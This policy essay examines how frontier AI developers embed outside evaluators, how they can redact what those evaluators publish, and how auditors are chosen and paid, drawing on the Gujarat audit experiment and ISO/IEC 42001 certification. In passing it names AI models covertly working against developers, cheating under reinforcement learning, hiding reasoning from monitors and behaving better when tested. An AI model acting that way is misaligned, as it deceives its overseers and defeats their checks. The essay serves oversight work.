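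Anthropic announced its agreement with METR on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and access to internal systems. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic explained that it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. It said it would instead show evaluators the evidence and have them share reasoned conclusions.

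METR has the highest of Anthropic's three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio is in this tier and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can still require redactions, but the evaluators can challenge these in public. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom after the review.

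OpenAI followed on 16 November with four organisations. Two of them, METR and Apollo Research, had already tested its models. The others were Transluce, a nonprofit laboratory that studies how models behave, and Goodfire, which works on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer. Each has its own agreement. The details in the table come from the organisations' announcements and press coverage, chiefly ITPro, UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

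| Agreement | What the evaluator studies | What it can see | Whom it can talk to | What it can publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic (six people) | Anthropic's risks, incidents and safety practices | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessment teams see, except customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Employees, who can share information as they would with a colleague, apart from the same exclusions | Its findings, with no veto by Anthropic. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow, predefined categories |
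| Apollo Research at OpenAI (six people, four months) | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice | Selected models, code, training data and monitoring records, for agreed periods | Employees whom OpenAI has approved. Apollo can suggest names | Two reports. OpenAI can request redactions of confidential information, including evidence |
| METR at OpenAI | Bad behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and probably a later test of its monitoring | Versions of the model saved during that run, records of what it did, and monitoring records | Researchers and engineers, depending on what the assessment needs | Its findings, after OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
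| Transluce at OpenAI (six weeks) | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests catch deception, manipulation and cheating | A handful of models, selected tests, many transcripts and safety case documents | The published terms do not list interviews | Its report, without any results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's internal models and systems | OpenAI's researchers, who are the main readers of its work | Selected findings as the work goes on |

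(Reinforcement learning is training by trial and reward, and it can teach a model to cheat if cheating earns the reward.)

OpenAI's four agreements differ too much for the public to treat them as one programme. Within the chosen training run and agreed access, METR can set its own priorities and follow up surprising results with new experiments. Goodfire mainly helps OpenAI's staff find and fix faults. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) likens this to contract work, and relays a report that OpenAI once considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined. Goodfire's work may well make models safer, but the White House Accord calls for an outsider to assess whether controls work, and Goodfire would be a poor choice to assess controls it had helped repair.

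Both companies chose their own evaluators. OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team, and it can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. These checks are sensible because one careless team member could leak a valuable secret. But the power to reject team members would also let a company keep out its best-informed critic, so the agreement should at least let the evaluator say publicly that the developer rejected someone. Some proposals would have the state assign auditors instead of letting developers choose them.

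Transluce has the clearest procedure for disputes. It first raises a disagreement over access or redactions with its contact at OpenAI, and can then take it to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee, the directors' committee that can halt a release. It can also approach the committee directly, and the committee will receive all its findings unredacted. Reporting to the committee matters most for models OpenAI uses only internally. If Transluce finds that one of them deceives its users, the directors who could act on it will be told, although Transluce will not tell the public.

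Evaluators' later employment at the developer has had much less attention. Transluce's published terms for the pilot do not mention it, although Transluce also has a general independence policy. An evaluator who hopes for a well-paid job at the developer has a reason to avoid offending it, even if no one has discussed a job. An agreement could require evaluators to leave the assessment as soon as they begin discussing a job with the developer, and bar them from joining the company for a year afterwards. A longer bar might drive good people away from evaluation, since there are few other employers in the field.

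### Apollo's approved contacts and the attestation rule

Apollo's agreement has the most unusual rules about conversations with staff. Suppose an OpenAI engineer wants to tell Apollo that colleagues switched off a monitoring system for a weekend while a new model was running.

If the engineer is not on the approved list, Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. If the engineer is on the list, Apollo can hear the whole story but cannot publish it until OpenAI formally confirms it (an attestation) or Apollo establishes it independently. The monitoring records might show the gap, but Apollo can check them only if they concern a model and a period that the agreement covers. If OpenAI declines to confirm the story and Apollo cannot find other evidence, Apollo cannot report what happened that weekend, but it can report that OpenAI declined and explain how this limits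 its conclusions.

The purpose of this is reasonable, since engineers can be wrong about work outside their own team and a published rumour can do lasting harm. Financial auditors also ask managers to confirm their statements in writing, but if the managers refuse, the auditors may decline to give an opinion on the accounts. Apollo could likewise respond to a refusal by declining to support any safety claim that the unconfirmed story would contradict.

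The rule could also expose the engineer. If only a few people on the list knew about the weekend, OpenAI would know who had talked once Apollo asked it to confirm the story. Apollo could reduce this risk by asking OpenAI to confirm many statements at once, including some that Apollo had already established from documents. Letting evaluators interview anyone in private under the agreement would be safer still. METR proposed private interviews in October, the day before Anthropic announced their agreement.

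OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo if sharing it would be technically infeasible, endanger security or reveal intellectual property. It has agreed not to withhold or redact anything merely because it is unfavourable. Outsiders can't easily enforce that promise, because most evidence of how a model was trained is also intellectual property, and a company could honestly give that reason for removing a finding it also disliked.

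Apollo's main protection is its right to describe its own limits. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls OpenAI's agreement to this an essential part of the pilot. Transluce has a similar right, and has promised to report what access it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. Readers who know that OpenAI refused to share a set of records can trust the report less on that subject, but they still won't know whether the records contained anything serious.

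### OpenAI's access and Altman's promise

Transluce states that its access "is not comparable" to an employee's. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR's assessment would be narrower than the one METR had proposed in October. METR had written that outsiders should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale pointed out that none of the four can read the company's internal messages.

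Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published seven weeks before the pilot, argued that meaningful testing requires "employee-equivalent access", partly because many risks depend on the procedures around a model as much as on the model itself. A day later, Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warned that embedded evaluation programmes "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions. It proposed building each assessment around safety claims that the evaluator tries to verify or disprove. OpenAI adopted that design for the pilot but did not give Apollo an employee's access. Apollo has called the pilot an ambitious first step.

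Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, defended the programme, saying that the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, chosen because they matter most for checking key safety claims. OpenAI also told NPR, in a report carried by Boise State Public Radio, that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations. It added that assessors have a way to obtain official statements about things they learn informally, apparently through the attestation process.

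Ahmad's argument has some force. Four teams with precise questions and the right records may learn more than a few people exploring a very large company without a clear focus, and limited access also reduces how much could be stolen. But an employee studying a problem can ask a colleague about it and then follow up in another team's files. OpenAI's assessors mostly can't, so their access isn't "employee-like" in any ordinary sense. Mowshowitz reaches the same conclusion, but welcomes the programme and thinks it plausible that OpenAI has met its commitments under the Accord. OpenAI could have met them without giving assessors employee-like access, because the Accord does not specify how much an external evaluator must see.

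The lack of standards is also only a partial excuse, because assessors can already document their working conditions using AEF-1, a standard published by the AI Evaluator Forum. Transluce plans to do so. If all four assessors did, outsiders could at least compare their terms in a common format.

### Anthropic by the same test

Anthropic's agreement comes much closer to the promise. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic staff can talk to METR's team as they would to a colleague working on alignment risk. The agreement excludes customer data and lawyers' advice. An ordinary employee might not see these either, so the exclusions don't make the comparison false, but they could still prevent METR from seeing a danger.

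The most worrying exclusion is model architecture, the model's design. Developers can partly monitor today's models by reading the reasoning that the models write out as text. A developer could change the design so that more of the reasoning took place in the model's internal numbers, where nobody could read it. An evaluator who could not see the design might then keep relying on this monitoring after it had become much less useful. Tests might reveal the change, but only if the evaluator thought to look for it.

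If a company's lawyers lead the investigation of an incident, their interview notes may be legally privileged, and METR would have to repeat the interviews after memories had faded. A developer could avoid this by having engineers write a factual account of every incident for evaluators to read, and keeping the lawyers' advice in a separate file. Because METR cannot see customer data, it cannot check directly how well Anthropic's filters work on real conversations, but it could plant test conversations and see whether the filters catch them.

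Redaction is harder to judge. In METR's earlier exercise with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies approved which non-public information METR could disclose. The October agreement is an improvement because Anthropic can remove only material in categories settled beforehand, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, though it must not reveal what Anthropic removed.

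Anthropic heavily redacted METR's November study of the pace of Anthropic's research. Sam McCandlish said in a statement in ETV Bharat that the study was separate from the embedded evaluation programme, so the October terms may not have applied. But the same conflict will come up again, because the details of what speeds up a company's research are both its trade secrets and the main evidence of how fast the danger is growing. No wording of the categories can fully satisfy both the company and the public. METR's right to object helps readers decide how far to trust the company, but doesn't let them check the finding.

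Anthropic says that evaluators of frontier models need expertise, independence, enough access, and freedom to publish their observations without prior restriction. Its own lowest tier does not meet the last requirement, because SecureBio needs permission to publish. That may be acceptable for a first, narrow study, as long as Anthropic discloses the restriction whenever it cites the result.

The company also compares its arrangement to banking, where regulators station examiners inside the largest banks. Jacob Krell of Suzu Labs replied in comments published by Global Security Mag that large banks get whole teams, with rotating staff. Rotation matters because people who share an office for years may become reluctant to criticise each other, but newcomers need time to learn how the company works. Replacing two of METR's six people every six months would be a reasonable compromise. The larger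 difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator with legal powers, and the bank cannot choose or remove them.

Most of the public detail about this agreement comes from Anthropic. Apollo and Transluce described their own terms with OpenAI, including the unflattering ones. A similar account from METR, written after several months inside Anthropic, would be better evidence than the company's announcement of how the access works.

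### The dismissals at OpenAI

Even under a good agreement, evaluators rely on employees to tell them where to look. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees who had worked on safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been the company's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face incident.

The three later said they worried that OpenAI was retreating from its promise of embedded evaluators. After the November announcement, Korbak wrote that embedded auditing would work only if auditors had an employee's access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". He called Altman's promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to "quietly walk back".

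OpenAI has defended its evaluator programme, but the NPR report carried by Boise State Public Radio gives no reason from the company for the dismissals. It also mentions contact with evaluators only in Korbak's case. Companies often keep personnel matters private. OpenAI may have had grounds unrelated to the evaluators, and the timing alone doesn't show that the company punished anyone.

Dismissing someone who has worked with evaluators may still make other employees more careful about what they tell an outsider, whatever the reason for the dismissal. An agreement could protect both the staff and the company by requiring a committee of independent directors to check the reasons before a developer dismissed anyone who had worked with evaluators in the past year. The evaluators could also interview the person before they left. A company with good grounds would lose perhaps a week, and would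 have a credible answer if people later accused it of retaliation. The committee could allow an immediate suspension when someone posed a security risk.

### Redacting a report without hiding its conclusion

It is too early to judge the new agreements by their results. Transluce planned to start in early December 2026, so its six weeks of work will end in January at the earliest. It intends to do a fuller assessment afterwards, in 2027. Apollo's pilot lasts four months.

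Readers will need to know how redactions changed a report. Suppose an evaluator plants 40 simulated attacks and the developer's monitoring misses 22. The developer asks to remove the number missed, because attackers could use it to estimate how often they would succeed. If the published sentence reads "monitoring missed some of the attacks", a reader may assume it missed two or three.

A good agreement would have the evaluator mark where material was removed, name the category the developer relied on, and describe the effect in words both sides agreed in advance. For example, "Monitoring missed [number removed for security], which is more than half" gives the public most of what it needs, though it also helps an attacker a little. The evaluator should also state whether the missing material makes its conclusion stronger or weaker, since readers will otherwise guess.

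The agreement should also limit how long a developer can review a draft, because otherwise it could delay an unfavourable report until after a launch. Ten business days would usually be enough, and the evaluator could then publish anything the developer had not objected to. If they still disagreed, a referee who works for neither side could read both versions and decide within a week. Some findings, such as an unrepaired security flaw, would have to wait longer. The evaluator could meanwhile publish a notice that a finding exists, with a date by which the developer must fix the flaw or explain to its directors why it has not.

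## Choosing and paying the auditor without buying the result

An evaluator who is free to publish may still soften a report in the hope that the developer will hire them again. When the evidence is ambiguous, they can choose the milder wording and believe it is fairer, without anyone offering a bribe or falsifying a result.

### How dependence arises without fraud

The most common reason auditors go easy on a developer is that they want repeat business. A small firm that gets most of its income from one developer risks losing that income if it offends the developer. Consulting work gives an auditor even more to lose. Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited, and ignored signs of fraud there. Koivula and Tlaie (2025) write in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* that many skilled assessors come from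 AI companies and may still hold shares they can't yet sell. Others may hope to work for a developer later. METR's founder, Elizabeth Barnes, has written that METR competes directly with the developers for staff, so its employees could often earn more at the companies they assess.

An evaluator can depend on a developer for access even when the developer doesn't pay it. METR acknowledged that its need for good working relationships influenced its joint assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026. It let any company withdraw silently before approving the release of its non-public information, so readers can't tell whether a fifth company took part and left. It also set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions, and sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main conclusions. METR stands by those conclusions. Leaving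 out weak claims is often good practice, but an evaluator that didn't need to be invited back might have investigated them further.

Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California legislator behind the state's new laws on AI auditors, has heard the same worry from evaluators. In Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*, she quotes them as saying, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in."

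An evaluator may also worry about getting its contacts into trouble. Two of the three safety employees OpenAI dismissed in October believe they lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). OpenAI disputes this and says the three broke its rules on sensitive information.

### What an honest report can cost

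Suppose an auditor charges a developer $2 million a year and expects to keep the client for five years. A critical report raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points. The expected cost of writing that report is:

0.30 × $2 million × 5 = $3 million

Now suppose that a false clean report has a 5 per cent chance of coming to light. A penalty for false reports costs the auditor only a twentieth of its full amount on average, so it offsets the $3 million only if:

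0.05 × penalty > $3 million, or penalty > $60 million

Actual penalties can be far smaller. The policy analyst Keller Scholl writes in *Don’t let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety* that the accountants of FTX, a failed cryptocurrency exchange, paid a fine of $745,000. A fine of that size would not make honesty cheaper in this example, even if every false report were discovered.

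The calculation treats the whole fee as profit and ignores conscience and reputation. If only a fifth of the fee is profit, the expected loss is $600,000 and the penalty must exceed $12 million. But if the auditor also sells the client $8 million of consulting a year, it has $50 million at stake over five years, and the penalty must exceed $300 million.

A small evaluator couldn't pay such sums, and a fine larger than a firm's assets deters it no more than a fine equal to them. Catching more false reports is more practical, since a 50 per cent chance of detection would cut the fine needed from $60 million to $6 million. Better still, someone other than the developer could choose the auditor, so that a critical report would no longer endanger the auditor's contract.

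### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence for this approach comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) describes a two-year experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with the state's pollution regulator.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with a high potential for pollution to submit a yearly audit. The plants in this experiment chose and paid private audit firms. The rules barred a firm from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row, required audit teams to be recertified every two years, and allowed the regulator to strike off a firm that filed inaccurate reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (then roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000, so many auditors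 were evidently not taking all the measurements.

The sample was 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly placed 233 under a new system and left 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

1. Assignment: The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. Payment: Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per audit from a common pool, enough to do the work and make a modest profit. The researchers raised this money for the study, so the plants did not pay into the pool.
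3. Re-checks: Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. Pay for accuracy: In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Near the end, the researchers re-checked a sample of plants under the old system without warning the auditors. The auditors had reported only 7 per cent of airborne particle readings above the legal limit, but the re-checks found 59 per cent above it. Almost three-quarters of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit, where they would show compliance without looking suspiciously good. Across all pollutants, the auditors wrongly reported about 29 per cent of readings as within the limit.

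The new system cut false passes by about 80 per cent. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more pollution at the plants assigned to them than at the plants that had hired them, so the improvement didn't come simply from attracting more honest firms. But some false reporting continued. Under the new system, 39 per cent of auditors' particle readings still fell just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent of the re-checks.

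Average pollution fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how widely the readings vary), mostly because of cleaner waste water. The size of the drop is uncertain because it partly reflects a few very dirty plants under the old system. When the researchers limited the influence of extreme readings, the estimate fell to between 0.11 and 0.14. The share of readings within the legal limit barely changed.

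Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, probably because the regulator punished them hardest. It threatened closure or cut off a plant's power more than 70 per cent of the time when a reading exceeded ten times the limit, but less than 10 per cent of the time for slight breaches. Truthful reports seem to have changed behaviour mainly where the regulator was likely to act on them.

The researchers introduced the first three parts together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. The bonus for accuracy started later, and the pollution that auditors reported under the new system jumped at the same time. This suggests that the bonus helped, but the researchers did not randomise it separately. They also argue that the parts depend on each other. Without re-checks, auditors could take a higher fee and still invent the readings. If plants still chose their auditors,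 auditors could win business by being known as lenient, even with re-checks or a common pool. And assigned auditors can't do the job properly if the fee doesn't cover the cost.

### From hundreds of factories to a handful of developers

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. Only six companies signed the White House Accord, and few organisations can examine a frontier developer in depth.

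Assignment should still help, since an auditor has less reason to please a developer that can't hire or dismiss it. But in a small market, a developer could influence the draw. If there were three qualified auditors and a rule against conflicts of interest, the developer could disqualify the strictest one by giving it a consulting contract. To prevent this, auditors on the list should agree to take no other work from any frontier developer.

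Each assignment should also last longer than a year, because an auditor may need months to understand an AI developer's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer periods when an auditor must first learn a complicated client's books. They add that auditors in a concentrated market have stronger reputations to protect but, citing recent American history, they doubt that reputation is enough without regulatory oversight.

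Re-checks are harder to transfer to AI audits. In Gujarat, a second team could measure the same chimney ten days later. An AI developer may have changed the model by then, so it would have to keep a copy of the audited version. A second team could rerun tests on that copy and reread a sample of release decisions, but two competent auditors may honestly disagree about whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Any pay for accuracy should therefore depend only on auditors' factual findings. Even then, auditors may concentrate on the checks they expect the second team to repeat.

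If there are six audits a year, repeating 20 per cent of them would mean repeating about one, and most developers' audits would not be re-checked. It would be better to repeat 20 per cent of the factual checks within every audit.

### Would competing verifiers be lenient?

Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, favours a competitive market. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a model in which the government decides what outcomes AI systems must achieve, and licensed private organisations compete to verify them. Developers opt in to gain a trusted signal and more legal certainty. California has adopted standards for such organisations, including rules on conflicts of interest.

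Freedman and Hadfield (2026) point out that the public learned of the summer's hacking incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. Competition is supposed to give verifiers a reason to invent better tests. The government still sets the goals and can revoke the licence of a verifier that fails.

Scholl thinks verifiers would do the minimum the government required and compete on speed and price. He compares them to credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bundled loans and paid an agency to rate the bundle. If an analyst thought a bundle did not deserve AAA, the safest rating, the bank could go to a more compliant competitor. The agencies had government recognition, as licensed verifiers would. But a strict agency lost business immediately, while the penalties for bad ratings were years away and never threatened the agencies' survival.

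A 2011 study by Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, supports this account. It compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies. The companies paid one agency and investors paid the other. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake.

The threat of losing a licence would help, but perhaps not enough. In the earlier example, an auditor with six similar clients has $60 million in fees to lose over five years. With a 5 per cent chance of detection, its expected loss is $3 million, which only just offsets the $3 million gained by leniency. An auditor with two clients has $20 million to lose, so its expected loss is only $1 million. The threat is therefore strongest against large auditors, but Scholl notes that governments have deliberately avoided destroying large accounting firms because so few would remain.

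Random assignment would stop developers from shopping for a lenient verifier. Scholl objects that it would also destroy the competition that Freedman relies on for innovation. It would end competition for clients, but Gujarat's auditors still competed for accuracy bonuses. An assigning body could likewise send more work to verifiers whose findings others could reproduce. It would have to allow for new methods, since a verifier that finds something everyone else missed may at first appear wrong.

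Scholl also doubts that private verifiers can protect facts from politics, since strong evidence of vaccine safety has not kept vaccines out of politics. But a government agency would have the same problem. Freedman makes a good case for outside verifiers working to public standards, but his model doesn't require developers to choose their own verifier, and Scholl gives a strong reason why they shouldn't.

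### Who pays the evaluators now

METR refuses payment from AI companies and relies mainly on donations. In August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in commitments in six months. Its funding page lists the Audacious Project, Schmidt Sciences, the Pew Charitable Trusts, the Packard Foundation and the UK's AI Security Institute among its supporters. A small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR no longer accepts donations from employees of frontier AI companies. Barnes had earlier written that METR was open to such donations within limits, one of which was that they make up less than half its funding.

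Apollo Research takes the opposite approach and generally asks clients for a fair market price. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) rules out payment that depends on the result, as well as other grants or investments from organisations Apollo evaluates. Staff with a financial interest in a company must stay out of its evaluation. These rules remove some of the worst incentives, and paid work can grow with demand. But an evaluator paid a flat fee this year could still lose next year's contract if the client dislikes the report. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) leaves the same gap. It opposes evaluators being owned by a frontier developer, doing other significant business with one, or being paid according to their findings, but it allows ordinary fees.

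Donors can create dependence as well. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress, lists in *Funders* a $22.7 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving in October 2026. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their ties to effective altruism, a movement that has funded much work on catastrophic risks from AI. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that evaluators, their donors and the industry are closely intertwined. It cites Page Hedley, the head of the evaluator Guidelight, who previously advised OpenAI on policy and ethics and directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy. Longview's pooled funds also support METR.

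Unlike a client, a donor who fears an AI catastrophe has little reason to want a lenient audit. But the donor's views could lead evaluators to overstate catastrophic risks or neglect other harms. In May, METR agreed that the risk from Anthropic's models was very low, which is some evidence against overstatement, but one case can't settle the question. A mix of donors with different views would offer better protection.

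### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it improves | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled levy: developers pay into a common fund, which pays auditors | No auditor depends on one client for its fee | Developers may influence the fund, or stop contributing if it is voluntary |
| Public funding | Auditors don't need the industry's money | Budgets can shrink, and officials may want a particular result |
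| Assignment by a third party | Developers can't shop for a lenient auditor | It needs several qualified auditors, who may still hope for consulting work or jobs |
| Rotation | Auditors have less time to grow close to a client, and a successor may find their mistakes | Each new auditor has to learn the company's systems, and the outgoing one may still want other work |
| Fee caps | Auditors rely less on one client, or on consulting for it | A cap on income from one client is hard to meet in a small market |
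| Refusal of payment | Auditors have no fee to lose | They still depend on donors and on access |

Gujarat's old system shows that rotation is not enough to keep auditors independent. Auditors had to leave a plant after three years, but a reputation for leniency could still get them hired by another. Rotation is more useful when someone other than the client picks the next auditor.

One kind of fee cap limits what an auditor can earn from an audit client for other services. EU law generally sets this limit, for listed companies, at 70 per cent of the client's average audit fee. For AI auditors, a complete ban on consulting for frontier developers would be simpler and safer. The other kind limits the share of an auditor's income that comes from one client. An auditor that worked only for the six Accord signatories, and earned the same from each, would get about 17 per cent of its income from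 each, so it would need other clients to meet a 15 per cent cap.

Pooling is more promising. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that each large developer contribute 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, or about $10 million to $50 million each in 2025 by their estimate. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and choose the assessors. Anthropic has endorsed the idea of pooling, according to Jefferson Public Radio, and Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants governments to contribute too. The federation's *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) proposes a body that would handle both accreditation and funding. Combining the two roles would be convenient, but a developer that gained influence over the body could affect both who qualifies as an auditor and who gets paid.

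The levy should be compulsory. If six developers contributed equally to a voluntary fund, any one of them could cut the fund's budget by a sixth by withdrawing after a harsh report. Until a law requires payment, the companies could at least sign binding commitments to pay for several years at a time.

The fund could then draw an auditor for each developer every three years, pay a fixed fee that covers the full cost of the work, and have a second team repeat some of the checks. Even a $10 million contribution could pay for several AAL-2 audits at the low end of Brundage and colleagues' estimate. The shortage of qualified auditors would probably be a bigger obstacle than the cost.

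## Accrediting the developer's own review process

Qualified auditors are scarce, and each can examine only part of what a developer does. An outside body could make their job easier by checking a developer's whole review programme and confirming, for a limited period, that it works. Several AI developers already hold a roughly similar certificate for meeting the standard ISO/IEC 42001. Older fields offer two other models. An accreditor inspects the programmes universities and hospitals use to review their own research, and American nuclear operators send staff to inspect each other's plants.

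### Certification to ISO/IEC 42001

ISO/IEC 42001 (*Information technology*, 2023) sets requirements for an "AI management system", meaning the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to manage its AI. It applies to any organisation that provides or uses AI, so a hospital that uses a chatbot and a frontier developer can hold the same certificate.

The company begins with a scope statement, which sets the boundaries of the management system. Sensiba's *Defining Your ISO/IEC 42001 Audit Scope* advises clients to describe the AI systems and activities under review and to specify the departments and locations. The company then decides which risks it would accept, assesses its AI against those criteria, and chooses controls. The standard lists reference controls, but a company can leave some out if it justifies this in writing. Managers approve the plan and accept any remaining risk.

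An outside certifier then checks the system. The cycle usually runs as follows, according to an online guide by shashankvaidya99 (2026), *Volume IX · ISO/IEC 42001:2023 · Edition 2026.1*:

1. Document review: The auditors read the company's documents and judge whether it is ready for a full audit.
2. Main audit: They check whether staff follow the documents, using interviews and a sample of records.
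3. Nonconformities: The company corrects the failures they find. It generally has to fix major ones before it can get a certificate, while a credible plan is enough for minor ones.
4. Decision: People at the certifier who did not take part in the audit decide whether to issue a certificate, which lasts three years.
5. Surveillance: The auditors return after about 12 and 24 months, and examine part of the system each time. A serious incident can prompt an extra visit.
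6. Renewal: A fuller audit takes place a few months before the certificate expires.

Anthropic (2025) announced its certificate in January 2025. The certifier was Schellman, which is accredited by the ANSI National Accreditation Board. A companion standard, ISO/IEC 42006, covers the competence of certifiers. Anthropic lists the certificate in an article about its commercial products, such as Claude for Work. The Cloud Security Alliance's public registry entry, *STAR Registry Listing for Anthropic, PBC* (2025), does not include the certificate's scope.

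OpenAI's *Security & privacy* says its ISO/IEC 42001 certificate covers its "consumer and business AI products and models". OpenAI's *Product compliance status* (2026) doesn't show whether that includes a particular product, because it lists products against several other standards but not this one. Google Cloud's *ISO/IEC 42001* says Google's certificate covers its cloud platform, its Workspace office software and the Gemini app. Microsoft lists two services, Microsoft 365 Copilot and Copilot Chat. None of these descriptions mentions a review board or models that only the company's staff use.

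A certificate is evidence that a company has an organised way of managing AI risks, but very weak evidence that any particular model is safe. Google Cloud acknowledges that the standard "does not mandate specific AI controls". EY CertifyPoint, which certified Google's quality management under a different standard, warns on that certificate that it gives no "assurance on the performance of the organization", because auditors check only a sample. Anthropic had been certified for a year and a half when it disclosed the eleven-month gap in its classifiers. The certifier may still have done its job properly, because an auditor can confirm that a company monitors its safeguards without testing each one.

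Certification also does little to make companies' decisions comparable. The standard requires a risk assessment process that can produce "consistent, valid and comparable results" when repeated, but each company sets its own criteria. Two developers could therefore make opposite decisions about equally dangerous models and both be certified.

A version for review boards would have to take some of these choices away from the developer. The scope would include every frontier model, even those used only by staff, and a common standard would set the minimum risk criteria. The certifier would also have to visit more often. Safety frameworks can change several times a year, as Anthropic's did in 2026, so a procedure approved at one annual audit might no longer be in use by the next.

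The public would need to see more of the results, too. Under Schellman's *ISO Business Policy*, the certifier marks suspended certificates in its client directory but keeps complaints about clients private unless a court orders it to disclose them. Outsiders would learn more from a short summary of each major nonconformity and how the developer corrected it.

### The PIP breast implants

A certifier can visit a company for years without examining its products. Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), a French manufacturer, filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical gel described in its approved design. Hundreds of thousands of women around the world received PIP implants.

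European law required a private certifier to approve PIP's quality system and the design of its implants before PIP could sell them. PIP hired TÜV Rheinland, a large German firm. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland's auditors inspected the factory eight times, each time with advance notice. Staff hid the industrial silicone before the auditors arrived. The auditors read the paperwork for the approved gel and found it in order.

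French inspectors uncovered the fraud in March 2010, after surgeons reported that an unusual number of implants were rupturing. A French court later sent PIP's founder, Jean-Claude Mas, to prison for fraud.

TÜV Rheinland argued that PIP had deceived it too, and courts disagreed for years over whether TÜV Rheinland was liable. In 2017, in a case brought by a German patient, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that certifiers had no general duty to make surprise visits, test devices or examine business records unless they had evidence that a device might not meet the requirements. But the auditors were unlikely to find such evidence if they examined only what PIP chose to show them. Laboratory tests of a few implants could have exposed the fraud, and so could PIP's purchase records, because the company was buying far less medical gel than its output required. EU rules adopted in 2017 require certifiers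 of such devices to make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and to test samples.

An AI developer could mislead a certifier without any fraud. In the imaginary internal audit described earlier, engineers retrained a model after the review board had approved it. A certifier who read only the board's file would have found it complete. To notice the retraining, they would have needed to compare the product customers were receiving with the approved one, which nobody did at PIP.

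A computer can do such a check on an AI model in minutes by comparing the fingerprints of two model files. Accounting for all of a company's computing power, the equivalent of checking PIP's purchase records, is much harder. Testing whether a model is safe is harder still, because the model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual, whereas a laboratory can identify industrial silicone with certainty.

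### How AAHRPP accredits research programmes

The work of the Association for the Accreditation of Human Research Protection Programs (AAHRPP) most closely matches what an AI accreditor would do. Organisations that conduct or review research on people, including universities and drug companies, can apply for its accreditation. A university's review board judges studies by the university's own staff, which may bring in grants and prestige, much as a developer's board judges models that bring in revenue.

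AAHRPP accredits a university's whole programme for protecting participants, not only its review board. This matters because a good board can't protect anyone from a study that researchers never submit to it.

Accreditation is voluntary and starts with a self-assessment, in which the organisation compares its programme with each of AAHRPP's standards and fixes the weaknesses it finds. It then submits its written policies. A reviewer may ask for changes, which the organisation has one year to complete. AAHRPP schedules a site visit only after the reviewer accepts the policies, so the visitors can concentrate on whether staff follow them.

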